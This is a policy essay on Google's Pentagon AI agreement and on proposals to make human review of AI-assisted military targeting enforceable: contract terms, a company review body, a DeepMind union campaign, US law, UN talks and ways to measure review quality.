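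In the contest, a commander would say "left" and software would turn the word into instructions for a drone swarm. Later stages were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". The Pentagon picked companies including OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Anthropic also applied, having concluded that its entry did not cross its own line on fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it. A company's contract terms are evidently a poor guide to which projects it will take on. Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" but was unwilling to work on drone swarms, whereas Anthropic was willing even though it had lost its Pentagon business over autonomous weapons.

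Google explains the apparent contradiction by distinguishing general access from custom work. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was providing access to its existing models, not building custom ones for the Pentagon, and called this a responsible approach. *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced Google's revised principles, had already said the company would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available.

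The distinction has some substance. An engineer who trains a model to steer armed drones knows what it is for and contributes directly to the weapon, while one who improves Gemini's summaries helps students and target analysts alike. Custom work also tends to make a weapon better, so refusing to do it can have a practical as well as a symbolic effect.

Critics doubt that it holds on a classified network. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* argues that the Pentagon could use general tools there for any lawful purpose, including those of the drone programme that Google had left. (The article's headline dates Google's exit from the contest to the day it signed the April agreement, but Google withdrew in February and the news came out in April.) The argument is exaggerated for flying drones, because models like Gemini are large and slow, but it is much stronger for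 target nominations, which Gemini could draft without any custom development.

The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan drew the opposite conclusion from Google's distinction, saying that general-purpose models carried "huge risks" for military use because nobody had trained or evaluated them for it. A company that builds a targeting tool has to decide what counts as an error and test for it, while one that supplies a general model can leave that to the customer. Google's ethics reviewers examined the drone contest as a single project, but nothing would prompt them to review each new use of Gemini.

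## Proposals for making human checks enforceable

An analyst who approves a target nomination every two minutes probably does not breach Google's agreement. Critics want to change that through stricter contracts, company governance, union bargaining and law. Their proposals face the same difficulties: the work is secret, the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with looser terms, and it is hard to measure whether a reviewer considered the evidence.

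### Turner's contract terms

The most detailed proposal is Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It would allow a company's AI in a targeting system only if an identifiable, legally accountable person forms an independent judgement about each attack, considering the nature of the target and the risk to civilians. The customer would also have to name a commander responsible for how the system is used overall, so that if analysts spent weeks approving summaries they hadn't read, blame would not fall only on the person who gave the final approval.

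Turner's framework covers AI that "materially contributes" to selecting targets, even as one component of another company's software. It would cover Gemini if the model drafted target nominations inside Maven, a use that Google's present clause may not cover. But Turner exempts intelligence analysis that supports a human targeting decision without replacing it, and the Pentagon could describe a summary of forty reports about a warehouse that way. He tells the company's reviewers to treat ambiguous cases as covered, but the customer's lawyers would not have to agree. A contract that listed the covered tasks, such as summarising evidence on a proposed target or ranking nominations, would leave less room for dispute.

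He also exempts systems that automatically intercept weapons already in flight, because waiting for a person could get people killed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado thought they were facing such a weapon. The exemption therefore covers a kind of decision in which human checks have already failed.

A separate standard restricts the use of bulk data to profile people who are not already under individual suspicion. In war zones, however, armed forces could use AI to identify previously unknown people. A program like Lavender might therefore be allowed, but an officer would have to judge each person independently before an attack, and spending 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man would not be enough.

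To verify all this, the company would see the Pentagon's legal analysis of how it planned to use the system, and an auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. Targeting work would have to run where the company could monitor it. On sealed networks, the company would supply only models built for narrow tasks such as translation. Their targeting abilities would be removed, and their licences would expire after 12 months. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore those abilities, and asks only that doing so take more effort than it is worth.

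The company would need the technical ability to suspend the service within 72 hours if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could end the contract once its reviewers had confirmed the violation, and it would have to suspend the AI within 15 days if the customer obstructed monitoring and did not restore access. A desk that approves one nomination every two minutes around the clock would approve 2,160 in 72 hours. Suspension could therefore stop a pattern of violations, but it would usually come too late for any particular target.

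Turner proposes refusing any contract whose classification rules would prevent this oversight. That is consistent, but it probably means refusing all targeting work on the Pentagon's closed networks, and the department has seven other companies it can ask. His terms became even harder to obtain in June, two months after he sent the proposal to Hassabis, when the White House issued a memorandum instructing agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system that US forces depend on.

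"Other transaction" agreements fall outside the standard federal contracting rules, as Tillipman explains in Lawfare. If Google's deal with the Pentagon is one, the two could have agreed on an auditor and a way to resolve complaints about hurried reviews. But a company that badly wants the contract has little leverage to insist on either.

### Who would apply the rules inside the company

Under Turner's framework, a seven-member body would review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signed it. At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war. The body would normally have ten working days for each review, with a possible extension of ten more.

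The body could not block a contract. If it found one non-compliant, the chief scientist or chief executive could proceed anyway after giving a written explanation. An annual report to the company's AI staff would disclose how often this happened, but not the reasons. Five of the seven members could send a finding about targeting to the board, though Turner writes that he included this power partly as something to concede in negotiations.

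Two or three members with security clearances would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary of whether the human checks were adequate. If the others doubted the summary, they could ask a second cleared person to look. This is a reasonable way to include people without clearances, but it works only if the government lets the cleared members see the deployment and agrees that their conclusions are not classified. Turner asserts that such conclusions belong to the company, but the Pentagon might well dispute that.

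Each member would spend at least a fifth of their working time on the job, for a total of at least 1.4 full-time posts, and the body would have a staff of at least four. That may be enough to examine contracts and investigate complaints, but not to follow thousands of target nominations a day. The body would therefore influence targeting decisions mostly beforehand, for example by insisting that the software show how old a record is or that a unit have enough analysts.

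The public would see almost none of this. Turner proposes that a company lawyer attend the body's deliberations so that its findings are legally privileged. He presents this as an advantage because a plaintiff could not force the company to disclose the findings, though the company could still choose to release them in its own defence. This would make matters worse for a family trying to learn whether Gemini had contributed to a mistaken strike, because there could be written evidence of a known problem that they could not obtain.

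Turner's plan also depends on the chief scientist, who would appoint the review body's members and could remove them. Turner designed it with Jeff Dean in mind, but Dean left Google in the summer of 2026. The plan provides for such a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair. Abolishing the body would require 30 days' notice to staff and disclosure of any unresolved findings against the company.

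Hassabis had preferred "real trust" to "trustless" structures as a way to make an AI company safe, according to Transformer. Kirsch opposed that view in *Trust is not Governance*, a June 2026 essay written four months before he resigned. The argument against relying on trust is that it depends on particular people, who may leave while the commitments still need to be kept. Staff who in April trusted Hassabis to restrain military work had a new head of the laboratory by the end of August.

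Hassabis worries that governance boards might not do the right thing in a crisis either. His concern is reasonable, because a board appointed by executives can share their incentives, and Turner's board could be overruled. But a formal board would at least leave a record of any objections. Employees currently cannot tell whether a leader argued against the April agreement and lost or never argued against it at all.

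### The DeepMind union campaign

Staff at DeepMind in London are trying to obtain some of these protections through a union. They are campaigning for independent ethics oversight, whistleblower protection and a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They also want to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to a union statement in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

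They do not yet have a recognised union. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Google declined voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks ended without agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot.

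Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, quotes a union officer who said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. The organisers expected a ballot within months, but there was no date for one. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that a separate union, Prospect, has gained access under a new law to Google's UK offices to recruit members. This access does not give Prospect the right to negotiate for anyone.

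The union would cover about 1,000 employees according to WIRED, or 1,200 according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Steinhorn's sources hope that more than half will vote. If just over half of the 1,200 voted, just over 300 votes would be enough to win, but Google could still argue that most of the office had not asked for a union.

Winning recognition might not give the union a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers argue staff may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. They appear to be right about the legal minimum, because when the committee imposes recognition in Britain, bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add more. The union would have to use pressure to win the right to refuse projects.

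Experienced AI researchers have some leverage because they are hard to replace. Liguori, who took part in the campaign before she left, told Steinhorn that companies "cannot afford strikes" by the people who maintain their models, but added that a strike was not close. Because of bad publicity, Google is already considering one demand, to amend the lifetime ban on criticism in existing contracts. But permission to criticise Google would not let employees reveal classified information, so it would do more to expose the company's decisions than hurried reviews at a headquarters.

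A right to refuse would do little for engineers who improve Gemini in general, because they have no separate military project to turn down. It would help staff assigned to a particular government deployment, who could also ask under Turner's framework whether that deployment complied with the rules. If they learned that executives had overruled a finding against it, the company could not make them keep working on it.

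The Pentagon could also respond to a refusal in London by using another company's model. The organisers hope employees at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to find a supplier without similar limits. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at American companies seemed more concerned about AI's threat to humanity's survival than about military contracts.

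### US law and the annual defence bill

Congress could avoid the problem of rival suppliers by passing a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Google's existing contract allows any lawful purpose, so if Congress made a use unlawful, the contract would no longer allow it, and no renegotiation would be needed.

Congress usually sets defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Recent acts have mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members may therefore learn of a revised directive before the public does, but neither requirement covers how long an analyst spent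 on a target nomination that a person approved. When Google signed its agreement in April 2026, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI.

To cover an analyst who spends two minutes checking a target, lawmakers would have to explicitly regulate AI-assisted target selection, not just autonomous weapons. They could require commanders to verify a target against evidence other than the software's summary, recheck records older than a set age, and keep logs for inspection. At Minab, a rule about old records would have drawn attention to the school's outdated entry.

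Secrecy is less of an obstacle for Congress than for Google. Congressional committees can receive classified reports, and the Pentagon's inspector general, who has a duty to report to Congress, can examine secret records. Lawmakers would still need to use those powers. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would let Google retire its own rules only once Congress had passed binding standards with independent enforcement. This is a sensible test for any bill, and a reporting requirement alone would not meet it.

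Congress could require the Pentagon to set different standards for prepared, new and moving targets and explain any exceptions. A fixed minimum review time would be a poor rule because these targets need such different amounts of checking. The department would keep some discretion, but inspectors could compare its records with definite standards.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. A group of government experts was instructed to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. No treaty specifically governing autonomous weapons was in force at the start of December.

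The experts' working drafts cover weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. They don't cover AI-assisted selection if an officer approves each target, however brief the review. A treaty on these lines could prohibit a drone that chooses its own target but still allow an analyst to approve an AI-selected target after a two-minute review. Governments could widen the text to cover software that prepares decisions for people, but states that already use such software would have a strong reason to object.

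In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked governments and organisations for their views on military AI in general, and the Red Cross used its reply to warn against people simply approving what an AI system recommends. So far the process has encouraged discussion but created no binding duties.

An international rule would apply to any government that accepted it, regardless of supplier. Compliance would be much harder to verify than with a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. To judge a target review, inspectors would need a foreign army's intelligence, which few armies would show them. A realistic agreement might require states to keep records and investigate their own strikes, while outsiders could examine only what those states chose to publish.

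### Measuring whether a review was meaningful

All of these proposals need some way to tell a real check from a formality. The simplest is for the software to record when a reviewer opens and closes each nomination. Very short times would reveal an obvious problem, but an average can hide rushed checks of new targets. Suppose reviewers spend one minute on each of 900 prepared targets and 30 minutes on each of 100 new ones. The average is 3.9 minutes, the same as if they had spent 3.9 minutes on every target, including the new ones. Logs are therefore useful only if they separate targets by type and by how recently someone verified them.

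Time on screen doesn't prove attention, so it would also help to record whether the reviewer opened the original reports or only Gemini's summary, and whether they looked at a current image. Reviewers could click through these without examining them, but a record that nobody opened any source for a new target would be strong evidence of a failed check.

Rejection rates are just as easy to misread. A headquarters where 2 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch them all would reject 2 per cent. So would one where 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth, but it would also approve 80 bad targets in every thousand nominations. If a commander demanded more rejections, officers could meet the quota by turning down valid targets. Turner's framework guards against some of this by requiring reviewers to explain each finding using several factors, not average review time alone.

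Airport security uses a more direct test, in which some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could similarly plant target nominations that it knew were wrong. If reviewers rejected 30 of 50, their catch rate on that kind of error would be about 60 per cent. Someone might fire at a planted target, so the system would have to block planted nominations from reaching a weapon. At half an hour each, 50 reviews would also take about 25 hours. Running the test in exercises would be safer, though officers may check more carefully when they suspect a test.

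Audits could measure errors in real operations. An independent team would re-examine the source evidence for a random sample of approved target nominations, without seeing the original reviewers' conclusions. Doing this before an attack could save lives, while waiting until afterwards would allow more time and add new information about who was there. The sample has to be random because investigators who look only at strikes that caused an outcry will miss mistakes that nobody reported.

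The sample also has to be fairly large. If 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. With 300, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. At four hours each, 300 audits would take 1,200 hours, or just under four weeks for eight people working full time. The US armed forces as a whole could spare that time, but the work would occupy a large part of the Pentagon's shrunken civilian-harm staff.
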